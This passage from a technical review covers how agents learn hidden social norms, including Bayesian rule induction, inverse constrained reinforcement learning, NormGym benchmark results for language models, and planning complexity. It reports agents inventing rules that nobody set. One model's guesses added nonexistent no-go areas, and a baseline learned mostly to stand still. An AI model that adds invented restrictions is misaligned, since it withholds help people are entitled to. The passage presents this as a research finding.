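Fifteen people would raise it to 0.96. One person crossing would reduce it to zero, because the robot assumes that nobody breaks the rule.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.3. If the zone leads nowhere useful and only 2% of people would cross it even without a norm, seeing the same ten people avoid it raises the belief from 0.1 to just 0.12. The robot therefore can't learn much from people avoiding a zone unless it already knows what they want.

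### Sixty-eight candidate rules

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, apply this kind of update to many rules at once. A Markov game is an MDP with several agents, each with its own reward. Their game is a simulated world where agents gather apples, which grow back faster when more apples are nearby and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

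Each agent sees the full state of the world and everything the other agents do. In POMDP terms, only the norms are hidden, and the other agents' actions are the observations.

A norm is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. A prohibition specifies some actions and an effect they must not have. For example, an agent must not move to a cell that holds apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline, as when a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% dirty must clean it within 20 steps. Combining features of the world with various thresholds gives 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, including some absurd ones, such as never moving while facing north.

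Any combination of these rules could be in force, so 20 candidates give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets, and 68 give about 3 × 10²⁰. Oldenburg and Tan avoid listing the sets by storing one probability for each rule and updating it as if no other rule existed. This mean-field approximation reduces the belief over 68 rules to 68 numbers.

The approximation overestimates the probability of rules that overlap. Suppose "never cross the zone" and "never cross the zone with a tray" each have a prior of 0.1, and the ten people who avoided the zone were all carrying trays. Either rule would explain what they did. An exact calculation gives each rule a probability of 0.47, but the approximation, which updates each rule separately, gives each 0.80.

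To judge how likely an action is under a rule, the learner plans as if it were the other agent. Q^ν(s, a) is the total reward that agent can expect after taking action a in state s, minus any penalties for violations, if ν is the only norm. The probability of the action is then:

Pr(a | s, ν) ∝ exp(Q^ν(s, a))

Suppose taking an apple is worth 1 more than leaving it. Without a rule, an agent takes it with probability 0.73. If a rule adds a penalty of 1 for taking it, both choices are equally good and the probability falls to 0.5. Seeing an agent leave an apple therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.5 ÷ 0.27, or about 1.86. Seeing an agent take one multiplies them by 0.68, which lowers the probability of the rule but not to zero. Starting from 0.05, the prior in the experiments, seeing ten agents in a row leave an apple would raise that probability to 0.96.

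Learners also assume that all other agents follow the same norms and know them for certain. This assumption is often false, but it lets a learner pool evidence from the whole group without working out what each agent believes.

### Acting on uncertain norms

The norm-augmented reward combines the agent's own interests with its belief about the norms:

R′ = R − Σ_N P(N | h) Σ_{ν∈N} C(ν) ν(h)

R is the ordinary reward, P(N | h) is the belief that N is the set of norms in force given the history h, and C(ν) is the penalty for violating norm ν. If an apple gives a reward of 1 and the penalty for stealing it is 1, an agent that is 80% sure stealing is banned still expects to gain 0.2 by stealing the apple.

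Since the outer sum covers every possible set of norms, Oldenburg and Tan use two shortcuts. With thresholding, an agent obeys every rule to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.95 and ignores the rest. The care robot would still cross the zone after seeing ten people avoid it, but not after fifteen. With sampling, the agent draws a set of norms at random according to its belief, follows it for 10 or 15 steps, and then draws again. A sampling agent will sometimes obey a rule it considers unlikely, which gives other agents evidence for that rule.

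Obligations need separate treatment because they can take many steps to fulfil. An agent normally pursues reward while taking account of prohibitions, without planning for obligations that might arise. When something triggers an obligation, the agent adds it to a queue and plans how to fulfil it, still taking account of prohibitions. It works through the queue in the order the obligations arose.

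This order ignores deadlines. If a care robot were already on its way to announce a meal, it would finish that job before calling help for someone on the floor, even if it had ten minutes to announce the meal and only four to make the call.

### What the learners picked up

In the first experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. A norm counted as believed if the learner gave it a probability of at least 0.95. In the table, recall is the share of the norms in force that the learner believed, and precision is the share of its believed norms that were in force. The figures are averages over 13 runs.

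| Steps watched | Recall, one norm | Precision, one norm | Recall, five norms | Precision, five norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Learning was fast. Oldenburg and Tan compare the 300 steps with the millions that agents need to learn norms by trial and error without a model. But their learner had large advantages, because it started with a model of the environment and a list of candidate norms that included the true ones.

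The learner also inferred many norms that did not exist. With five norms in force it learned roughly 13, and with one it learned nine or ten. Some of the extra norms overlapped with real ones, and others reflected situations that never came up. For example, the learner inferred that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty, because the cleaner never let it get that dirty. Precision got worse as the learner watched for longer.

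The learner also made the opposite mistake. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaner, but they had to chase the cleaner around to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average belief in this duty was only 0.4.

When the experienced agents followed all five norms, total reward kept rising and few apple fields dried out, whereas without norms the fields dried out quickly. The cleaning duties contributed most to these benefits, and the bans on picking apples from sparse areas had little effect.

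Another experiment tested whether norms survive as members are replaced. Six agents, two in each role, had limited lifespans, and when one died, a novice took over its role. Three of the original six knew the norms. Over three generations, a ban on taking too many apples persisted even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but agents forgot the obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps.

One reason is that each obligation applied to a single role, so a novice often had only one other agent to learn from. Sampling probably made this worse, because agents drew a new set of norms every 10 steps and abandoned any obligation missing from it. To complete an obligation that takes 25 steps, an agent has to draw it about three times in a row. The probability of this is 0.73 if the agent's belief in the obligation is 0.9, but only 0.13 if its belief is 0.5. As belief weakens, agents complete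 the obligation less often, which gives novices even less evidence for it.

In the last experiment, three novices started with no norms. They tried out rules at random, took each other's behaviour as evidence and converged on shared norms. Many of these had no use, such as a ban on moving while facing east, which apparently emerged in 6 of the 13 runs.

### Recovering constraints from demonstrations

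Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) also infers rules from behaviour, and usually assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's reward. If the demonstrator passes up reward, the learner looks for a constraint that would explain why. The method developed from *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), which assumes that the probability of a path is proportional to exp(reward) if the path breaks no constraint, and zero otherwise.

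Suppose three routes lead to a laundry: a staff corridor with a reward of 3, the main hall with a reward of 2, and the garden with a reward of 0. The expert always uses the hall. Without constraints, the expert would choose the hall with probability 0.26. Banning the corridor raises that probability to 0.88, while banning the garden raises it only to 0.27, so the method infers a ban on the corridor. Banning the garden as well would raise the probability to 1. Since banning an action the expert never took can't make the demonstrations less likely, the method must favor fewer constraints.

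*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2020) gave the approach its name and replaced the list of possible constraints with a neural network. Its algorithm trains a policy under the current constraints, compares the policy's behaviour with the expert's, adjusts the constraints to discourage whatever only the policy does, and repeats. It can handle continuous movement and does not require the transition probabilities. However, the network scores each state and action without using earlier events, so it cannot learn a contrary-to-duty obligation unless the state records the earlier violation.

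Recent results show how hard it is to learn constraints this way. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, recorded 40 human demonstrations of each of four simulated robot tasks. They compared ICRL with a variant that estimates a probability distribution over constraints, and with their own method, SafeQIL. SafeQIL lowers the estimated value of actions in states unlike those in the demonstrations, but does not recover the constraints. The table gives the average safety cost, with the average reward in brackets. For ICRL, it shows the results from whichever of two settings had the lower cost.

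| Task | Human | No constraint | ICRL | ICRL variant | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0 (11.4) | 49.2 (27.5) | 42.8 (−0.5) | 63.0 (21.9) | 34.2 (5.3) |
| Circle within boundaries | 0 (24.3) | 392.2 (58.8) | 34.1 (8.2) | 5.5 (26.3) | 29.3 (27.1) |
| Press buttons | 0 (14.1) | 299.3 (19.5) | 145.9 (−15.8) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) |
| Push an object | 0 (7.5) | 245.4 (1.5) | 178.8 (1.2) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 57.2 (−0.6) |

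The people completed every task at zero cost. The learning methods came close to this only on the circling task, where the constraint is a simple boundary. On the first task, ICRL's other setting had a cost of 62.6, higher than with no constraint. Results also varied widely between training runs. I would not rely on any of these methods for a norm that a robot must never break.

ICRL can also require unsafe behaviour during training, because the learner tries policies that may violate the constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by using only safe demonstrations. The method uses them to learn how the robot moves, then simulates similar behaviour that would have earned more reward. If nurses always pass a metre from a bed when half a metre would be quicker, the method treats the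 closer path as a probable violation without any robot having to try it. In simulated robot tasks, it recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from fixed datasets.

### When the demonstrator sees more than the learner

These ICRL methods are designed for problems where the agent sees the state. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) classifies 18 kinds of method by features such as whether transitions are random and how many agents there are, but not by whether the state is hidden.

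A learner can infer the wrong norm when it lacks information that the person it observes has. Suppose a nurse hears voices in room 4 and waits outside. The robot cannot hear them, so it may infer a ban on entering room 4 when the real norm is against entering occupied rooms. To learn the real norm, it needs a model of what the nurse could hear.

The closest work on ICRL is *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024), which infers constraints on treatment from a patient's whole record. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The whole record matters because whether a dose is safe can depend on earlier doses. But the method does not calculate a belief about the patient's hidden condition, and it trains on examples of violations as well as expert treatment.

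Researchers have gone further in inferring rewards in POMDPs. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, learned reward functions from a few demonstrations in problems with tens of thousands of states. They identify two obstacles that would also affect ICRL. The expert and the learner have different information, which increases the number of demonstrations required, and most methods must repeatedly solve a POMDP. They reduce the number of demonstrations needed by giving the learner task rules in temporal logic. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) requires the learned policy to satisfy such rules with at least a chosen probability. In both papers, people write the rules by hand, and the agent learns only the reward.

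### Moral scores in text adventures

Text adventure games are partially observable because the player reads a description of the current scene and has to remember or guess the rest. An agent can learn which actions are wrong from moral scores for each action. Unlike demonstrations, these scores can mark an action as wrong even if people often do it.

*Ethics in Action* (Li, Devidze and colleagues, 2024) criticises earlier agents for giving each action a fixed score at the moment of choice, without considering its consequences. For example, breaking a window might get a bad score even if it is the only way to rescue someone, and picking up a knife might seem harmless even if the agent is about to stab someone.

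Their method makes the moral scores a constraint during training, so the agent can learn to account for later consequences. It uses a Lagrangian multiplier, like those used for CPOMDPs, and meta-gradient learning, which adjusts settings of the learning process according to how they affect the results. Li, Devidze and colleagues describe the outcome as a trade-off between immoral behaviour and performance, so the constraint does not rule out immoral actions.

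### From what people do to what they ought to do

The main objection to learning norms from behaviour is that people avoid things for many reasons besides norms. Anwar and colleagues illustrate ICRL with an expert who takes the longer of two bridges because there is a lion on the shorter one. The algorithm correctly learns to avoid the shorter bridge, but the expert had no duty to avoid it. Scobee and Sastry's examples of constraints include both a speed limit and the maximum acceleration of a car's engine. Their method treats the two alike, although a driver can break only the speed limit.

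The difference matters when circumstances change, though it may not matter if the robot only has to copy the behaviour. If the lion leaves, the robot should use the shorter bridge, but if the law closed the bridge, the robot should keep away until someone lifts the ban. A robot that can't tell a norm from a danger also won't know whether to apologise for crossing.

An observer can also mistake individual taste for a norm. In a review of reinforcement learning and machine ethics, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) note that some examples of learning human norms look more like learning preferences, such as a robot chef that learns which meals its owner likes. Watching many people can help, since they are less likely to share a taste than a rule, but their shared behaviour may still have another cause, such as a fear of lions.

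Modeling violations explicitly addresses part of the objection. Suppose the care robot assumes that 2% of passers-by would cross the zone despite a rule. After ten people avoid the zone, its belief that the rule exists rises to 0.76 instead of 0.80. If the next person crosses, the belief falls to 0.18 instead of zero, so the robot can still learn that the rule exists.

The model also needs to allow for people who try to comply and fail. Suppose a learner assigns a 90% probability to farmers paying their cleaner at each opportunity if they have a duty to, and 10% otherwise. Three payments in ten opportunities then reduce the odds that the duty exists by a factor of 6,561. But if the learner accounts for farmers succeeding only 30% of the time when they try to pay, the same evidence multiplies the odds by about 4.6. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that better learners should recognise such failures,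 as well as cases where agents comply with a supposed rule by accident.

Sanctions are more direct evidence, because they show how people react to a violation. Suppose someone who crosses the zone is reprimanded half the time if there is a rule and 1% of the time if there is not. After the crossing that lowered the robot's belief to 0.18, a reprimand would raise it to 0.91, while silence would lower it to 0.10. Oldenburg and Tan left sanctions out of their experiments but point out that sanctions are both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply. NormGym tests whether language-model agents can learn norms from sanctions.

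A shout can also be a warning about a wet floor, so the robot should consider dangers as well as rules. It could use what people say, and whether they still object after someone has crossed safely, to help tell the two apart.

Sanctions show what a community enforces, which may not be what is right. If care home staff enter bedrooms without knocking and scold colleagues for wasting time by knocking and waiting for an answer, a robot would correctly infer a norm against knocking. Designers who want it to knock anyway have to give it that rule themselves.

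## NormGym, where agents must discover a community's hidden rule

In NormGym, by Li and colleagues, an agent new to a community must finish an errand in a simulated café, library or similar place while learning what the community allows. Every violation brings a public sanction, but the agent gets no list of possible rules. Oldenburg and Tan, by contrast, gave their learner a list of 68 candidate rules and left out sanctions.

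### A visible world and a hidden norm

The underlying model is a mixed-observability MDP, which is a POMDP in which the agent sees part of the state directly. The agent sees the map and everyone's position, but not the norm, which never changes. The usual belief update therefore only has to cover the possible norms, using how everyone moves and who receives a sanction as evidence. Each norm is a condition on moves, and when a move fails it, a red cross immediately appears on the agent that made it.

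Each agent has two goals, to reach a target and then to leave. It earns 10 for each goal and loses 0.1 per step, 5 for each collision it causes and 20 for each norm violation. A single violation cancels the reward for both goals, while a hundred extra steps would lose only 10. An agent that knows the norm never gains by breaking it if a permitted route leads to the same goals.

An agent that does not know the norm has to risk breaking it. When only the exit remains, the agent should use a door if the probability that it is forbidden is below about 50%, which is the reward of 10 divided by the penalty of 20.

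### Fifty arbitrary rules

The 50 norms belong to four families:

| Family | Norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes two steps left from the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right |

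The rules are arbitrary so that a language model cannot do well by recalling customs from its training data. Arbitrary rules also make the task harder than joining most real communities, where a newcomer can guess which rules would be sensible.

For each norm, the newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. Most of the other agents know the norm and obey it, but one ignores it, which gives the newcomer a chance to see sanctions. After every step, a language-model agent writes down its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess.

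Li and colleagues then freeze the last guess and give the agent three new errands in the café and three in a place it has not seen. They arrange each errand so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A planner that ignores norms finishes every errand but breaks the norm each time.

### Learning the norm and following it

The main measure is joint success, the share of errands the agent finishes without any violations. Task success ignores violations and gives half credit for reaching one of the two goals. The table gives percentages.

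| Agent | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, new places | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Better deep-learning baseline | 44.4 | 0 | 0 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
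| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Best human result per norm | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 | 88 | 100 |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed 56.0% of the café errands when it had to discover the norm, but only 9.3% when told the norm. Most of its failures therefore came from not learning the norm rather than being unable to follow it. Li and colleagues did not run the same check on Opus 5. Four smaller open-weight models scored between 0% and 3.3%.

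The three café errands for each norm depend on the same guess, so the 150 errands are closer to 50 independent results. With 50 results, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 14 percentage points, so Opus 5's overall lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may be due to chance. The paper has no scores for the newer models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released.

The deep-learning baselines are neural networks that learn by trial and error. Li and colleagues trained a separate network on each norm for a million steps, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the better baseline reached 98.3% task success in the café. With the penalties, it mostly learned to stand still. It spent 55% of its steps waiting, and in a fifth of the tests it did nothing else. Joint success rose only from 8.7% to 12.7%.

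The human figure of 88% uses only the best result for each norm, because Li and colleagues wanted to check that the errands were solvable. It therefore does not show how well a typical person does. Fifty people each tried two norms, an average of four attempts at each of the 25 norms in the human study. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 41% chance would be enough for at least one of four people to succeed 88% of the time. Since 41% is below Opus 5's score, the comparison does not establish that people do better than the best models.

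### Own mistakes and other agents' mistakes

Li and colleagues also tracked the accuracy of the written guesses. GPT-5.6 Sol scored every guess against the true norm on a scale from 1 to 7, and human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of 300 scores. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions.

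An agent's guesses about the hidden rule improved most after it broke the rule itself, less after it saw others break it, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six cells of an agent of another colour. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction. It dropped this guess only when one of its own moves brought a penalty.

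One of those moves should have been enough to rule out the agent's theory, because NormGym penalises every violation. Even if the agent had thought that nine violations in ten go unpunished, 173 unpunished moves should have reduced the odds of its theory by a factor of about 80 million. An exact belief update also gives the agent's own violations the same weight as anyone else's, because the same move in the same situation is equally good evidence whoever makes it.

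Part of the difference may come from how Li and colleagues present the evidence. The agent's own sanctions are described in the prompt text, but other agents' sanctions appear only as red crosses in the image. The agent's memory holds the last ten steps and up to five older steps on which it was penalised. It records where the other agents were but not whether they were sanctioned. This could explain why an agent forgets other agents' violations. It explains the 173 moves less well, because about three of them happened at every step, in plain view.

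Tests in group chats suggest that strong models can learn from compliant behaviour in some settings. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) gave models a conversation whose members follow an unstated norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions with a single word, and asked for the next message, with no sanctions. When the prompt included a hint that a local pattern or norm might be relevant, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 47.4% to 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 36.8% to 84.2%. The average across eight models rose only from 33.2% to 46.1%. The test has just 38 scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also acted as the judge, so it may have favoured its own answers.

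In *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), the chat continues and the other members react to breaches. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the norm less often after their first breach when they had seen more examples of compliance before it (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). Four open-weight models showed no such link.

The kind of evidence probably matters more than a hint. The prompt already told NormGym's agents to infer the group's norm, so the lack of a hint can't fully explain their difficulty. A model can directly copy a one-word answer in a chat, but when an agent walks past the bottom door, an observer can infer a rule only by working out that the agent would otherwise have used that door.

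### Habits that nobody enforces

An agent can also succeed by copying everything the others do, without distinguishing the rule from their other habits. To test for this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored perfectly on six of the norms. On one of the other two, a ban on using the bottom door, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses.

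Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found much more copying. In their test, a newcomer answers difficult exam questions alongside a group whose members share their reasoning only with those who follow a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Anyone else gets the reply "No response." Newcomers that only remembered earlier rounds rarely picked up the norm, but they did better with an added component that edits each answer to fit the group's norm. When individual members also had habits that nobody enforced, the models that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most habits.

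Wynn and colleagues limited answers to 200 words and gave members habits that used up much of that limit, such as opening with a sonnet, but this did not help. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the editing role, the newcomer's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Young children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside.

The two tests differ in ways that could explain the results. NormGym's red cross marks the offending move, while "No response" rejects a whole answer without showing what was wrong. Li and colleagues also ran their check on only one model, using norms it had already mastered.

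An agent that obeys invented rules can also achieve joint success if it finishes within 100 steps. Opus 5's final written guess often contained four or more rules, of which 43% were invented and 29% restated the task. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added an exit route and several no-go areas that did not exist. A care robot with the same tendency might stay out of rooms where residents need it.

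### Training on some norms and testing on others

Li and colleagues next tried to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to learn norms in general. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17, with separate training for each family.

| Training task | Joint success on unfamiliar norms | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 23.5% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choose a permitted action | 2.0% | 43.1% |
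| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 0% | 23.5% |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The 13.7% success rate is 7 out of 51 attempts, with three errands for each of 17 norms. After the combined training, the model did much better on its exercises, judging 83.6% of moves correctly under norms it had not trained on. But during the full test, its guesses still hardly changed in response to what other agents did.

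The strict scoring may account for some of the gap. An agent with a 10% chance of a violation on each move would get through 20 moves without one only 12% of the time. The experiment also provides little evidence about larger models, which start from a much higher level.

### What an explicit belief would achieve

The tested agents write their guesses in ordinary language. They could instead store a probability for each of the 50 norms and update it after every step. Because sanctions are immediate and never wrong, the agents would only have to rule out norms that forbid an unpunished move or permit a punished one.

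An agent that walks for four turns in a row without a red cross can rule out eight of the eleven procedure norms: the two about odd and even turns, the three that forbid every third turn, and the three that require a pause after one, two or three moves. If the first cross appears on the fourth move, "move three, wait one" is the only one of those eight still possible.

With ten agents, 200 steps and 50 norms, the computation takes at most 100,000 yes-or-no checks, which is trivial. Li and colleagues' planner achieves 100% joint success when given the norm, so a program that combined the planner with this belief would probably come close. It would fall short when more than one candidate norm remained after 200 steps, for instance because no agent had tested whether a zone may hold one agent or two.

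Neither the paper nor its appendices include such a baseline. The closest task is the training task in which Qwen3-VL-4B picks the norm from a list. Its accuracy on unfamiliar norms rose from 16.6% to 47.0%, so a small model often chooses wrongly even when the list includes the correct answer.

The comparison with the language models would also be unfair, because the program would start with the list of 50 norms. To make it fairer, a language model could suggest the norms, and the program could check each one against the full record of moves and sanctions. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes similar earlier work in which language models suggested likely goals for a Bayesian system to evaluate. In NormGym, the program would have rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's theory about distance at the first of the 173 moves, but it could never find a norm that the model had not suggested.

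The updates would be less decisive in real communities. If onlookers punished only half of violations, an unpunished move would only halve the odds of a norm that forbids it, though ten such moves would still reduce them about a thousandfold. Sanctions may also come late or in private, and norms can change, so an agent would have to keep some probability on rules it had ruled out. In NormGym, neighbours follow a script and each community has one norm. If any combination of the 50 norms could apply, there would be about 10¹⁵ possibilities.

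NormGym also leaves out uncertainty about the facts that determine whether a move is a violation, because its newcomer always sees them. A care robot that cannot see who is in a room would need a joint belief about the norm and who is in the room.

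## How the cost grows with hand-written and with learned norms

A joint belief about which norms are in force and which rooms are occupied soon becomes large. With 50 candidate norms, only one of them in force, and 16 rooms that may each be occupied or empty, it covers 50 × 2¹⁶, or about 3.3 million, combinations. If any subset of the 50 norms may be in force, the number rises to about 7 × 10¹⁹. Designers who write the norms by hand avoid this uncertainty, but their models still grow because the agent must keep track of its status under each norm.

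### What the complexity results say

Planning is manageable when the agent sees the state and very hard when it does not. It is harder still for a team, and if the task has no time limit, no method can solve every problem.

The precise results concern a yes-or-no question. Given a model, a number of steps T and a target K, does some policy earn an expected total reward of at least K? Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give the answers for cases where T is smaller than the number of states:

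- For an MDP, the question is P-complete. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as a time that grows with the square or cube of the input's size.
- For a POMDP, it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- For a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents, it is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could guess an answer and only had to check it.

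"Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it. A POMDP planner can examine possible histories one at a time and reuse the same memory, but there may be exponentially many histories. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that POMDPs probably have no polynomial-time method. They prove that Dec-POMDPs have none, and they expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time.

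The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares of a large grid and shows each agent only one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to one valid tiling. Since neither agent knows the other's square, they can be sure of losing no points only if both have memorised the same valid tiling of the whole grid. For a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 squares, the agents need 40 steps to receive their positions, but each policy must specify a tile for more than a million squares. Teammates therefore need whole policies that fit together, and cannot choose the best action for each belief separately as a single agent can.

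In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identify classes of team problems whose complexity ranges from P to NEXP, and give polynomial-time methods for two kinds of goal-directed task. Letting the agents communicate does not change the worst-case complexity in the classes they study.

Without a time limit, the question about POMDPs is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every model. The agent may need unlimited memory, and there is no general rule for when a program has searched far enough. Discounting makes approximate answers possible. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.98, the rewards after step 422 add less than 0.01 to the total, so a planner can ignore them.

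That workaround doesn't apply to a limit on lifetime violations. In general, no algorithm can decide whether a robot can keep its chance of ever walking in on someone below 5%. The problem becomes decidable if the chance must be zero, because a program then only has to track which states remain possible, as a shield does.

### How much experience an agent may need

These results assume that the agent has a model. An agent that must learn the model also needs experience, which theorists measure in samples, or episodes. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) explains the worst case with a combination lock. At every step, one action is correct and all the others ruin the attempt, but the agent can't tell which kind it took until the episode ends. It has to try whole sequences of actions, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially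 with the length of the episode.

The timing of sanctions can matter more than their number, so a care home could create such a lock by accident. Suppose the robot makes ten choices in a shift, each with four options, and staff tell it only at the end of the day whether everything was acceptable. If only one sequence is acceptable, the robot has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences to try, which would take about 2,900 years at one a day. If staff objected to each mistake at once and let the robot try again, it would make at most 30 mistakes.

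Liu and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of samples is enough if observations always carry some information about the hidden state. Their "weakly revealing" condition requires any two mixtures of different hidden states to produce different patterns of observations, and a number α measures how different the patterns must be. For a sensor that is right with probability p in both occupied and empty rooms, α is 2p − 1. That gives 0.8 for the care robot's 90% sensor, 0.2 for a 60% sensor and zero for a coin toss. According to *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023), the best guarantees at the time required data in proportion to 1/α² or more. If the data needed grows as 1/α², the 60% sensor needs 16 times as much as the 90% one.

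If the agent must combine m observations to tell states apart, the required data can again grow exponentially, this time with m. Computation also remains hard, because Liu and colleagues' algorithm must solve POMDPs as it learns. It keeps every model that fits the data reasonably well and follows the best plan under the model with the highest achievable reward. This encourages exploration, but a care robot using it would assume that a shortcut through the bedrooms was allowed until it had evidence to the contrary.

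### What a worst case leaves open

A worst-case result shows that no fast method solves every problem of a given kind, but not how common the hard problems are or whether a particular care home presents one. Junges and colleagues' shields handled billions of possible sets of states even though their problem is EXPTIME-complete. Conversely, a polynomial-time method can be useless if its input is enormous. An MDP planner runs in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number may be exponential in the number of norms.

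*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies complexity results to moral theories. It surveys problems of prediction, rule-following, strategy, logic and learning, finds most of them intractable, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". Stenseke also questions the common view that rules require little computation. In cited work by Lindner and colleagues, checking a given plan takes linear time under one simple version of deontology, while the same check is PSPACE-complete under utilitarianism. But the quick check assumes that someone has already supplied the rules and settled what they mean, which may have taken a great deal of reasoning or learning.

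The conclusion about perfect machines applies only to a machine that must solve every problem optimally. A robot with one locked cupboard it must not open can comply perfectly. Stenseke acknowledges that the results may have limited relevance to particular systems, and that machine learning often works better than theory can explain. The analysis is more useful for its attention to trade-offs between time, memory, knowledge and data. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes a related trade-off between how many beings an agent considers and how deeply it reasons about their interactions, and treats ethical theories as efficient strategies for different circumstances.

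### Which quantity grows

Adding world states causes relatively little difficulty in an MDP, but in a POMDP it also enlarges every belief. A longer history multiplies the number of situations a policy must cover. Each norm that needs its own memory multiplies the number of states, while simple bans can share a single record. Each extra agent adds its own private histories.

Ten more candidate norms add only ten hypotheses if just one norm can be in force, but they multiply the number of hypotheses by 1,024 if any combination is possible. Training data differs from the other five because people often have to supply it, by labelling actions, giving demonstrations or putting up with mistakes.

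| Approach | What mainly drives its cost | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Logic compiled into a product model | Norms that need memory, multiplied by world states | The best policy for the model, if the planner solves it exactly |
| Team norms ranked by severity | Agents and the length of their histories | A strict order for comparing plans, but not the best plan |
| Ethical theory as a linear constraint | World states, or beliefs if the state is hidden | Every accepted policy satisfies the constraint in the model |
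| Constrained POMDP | Length of history | Average cost within the budget, if the solution is exact |
| Shield | Sets of possible world states | No violations, if the model includes every possible event |
| Asking about hidden ethics | Candidate utility functions, multiplied by world states | The best expected result for those candidates, if the agent plans exactly |
| Rule induction from behaviour | Candidate norms | A probability for each rule, with no limit on violations |
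| Constraints from demonstrations | Training data | Usually no limit on violations |
| Language-model agent in NormGym | Training data and the history it must read | None, only a measured success rate |

### Five, ten and twenty norms

If each norm for the care robot in the 16-room building needs a three-state record, as the duty to call for help after finding someone on the floor does, the product model has 16 × 3ᴺ states for N norms. If the robot cannot see the facts that determine whether it has complied, its belief needs a probability for each of these states.

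The alternative is a classifier that learns to label actions as violations. Suppose the home lists 1,000 candidate norms, and an action is a violation if it breaks any of the N norms in force. Staff label examples, and the learner looks for a set of N norms that fits all the labels. Stenseke gives a standard formula for the number of examples needed:

n = (1 ÷ ε) × ln(|H| ÷ δ)

Here |H| is the number of hypotheses, ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the chance that the sample is misleading. The table uses ε = 1%, δ = 5% and eight bytes for each probability in a belief.

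| Norms in force | States in the product model | Memory for one belief | Labelled examples for the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,888 | 31 kilobytes | 3,274 |
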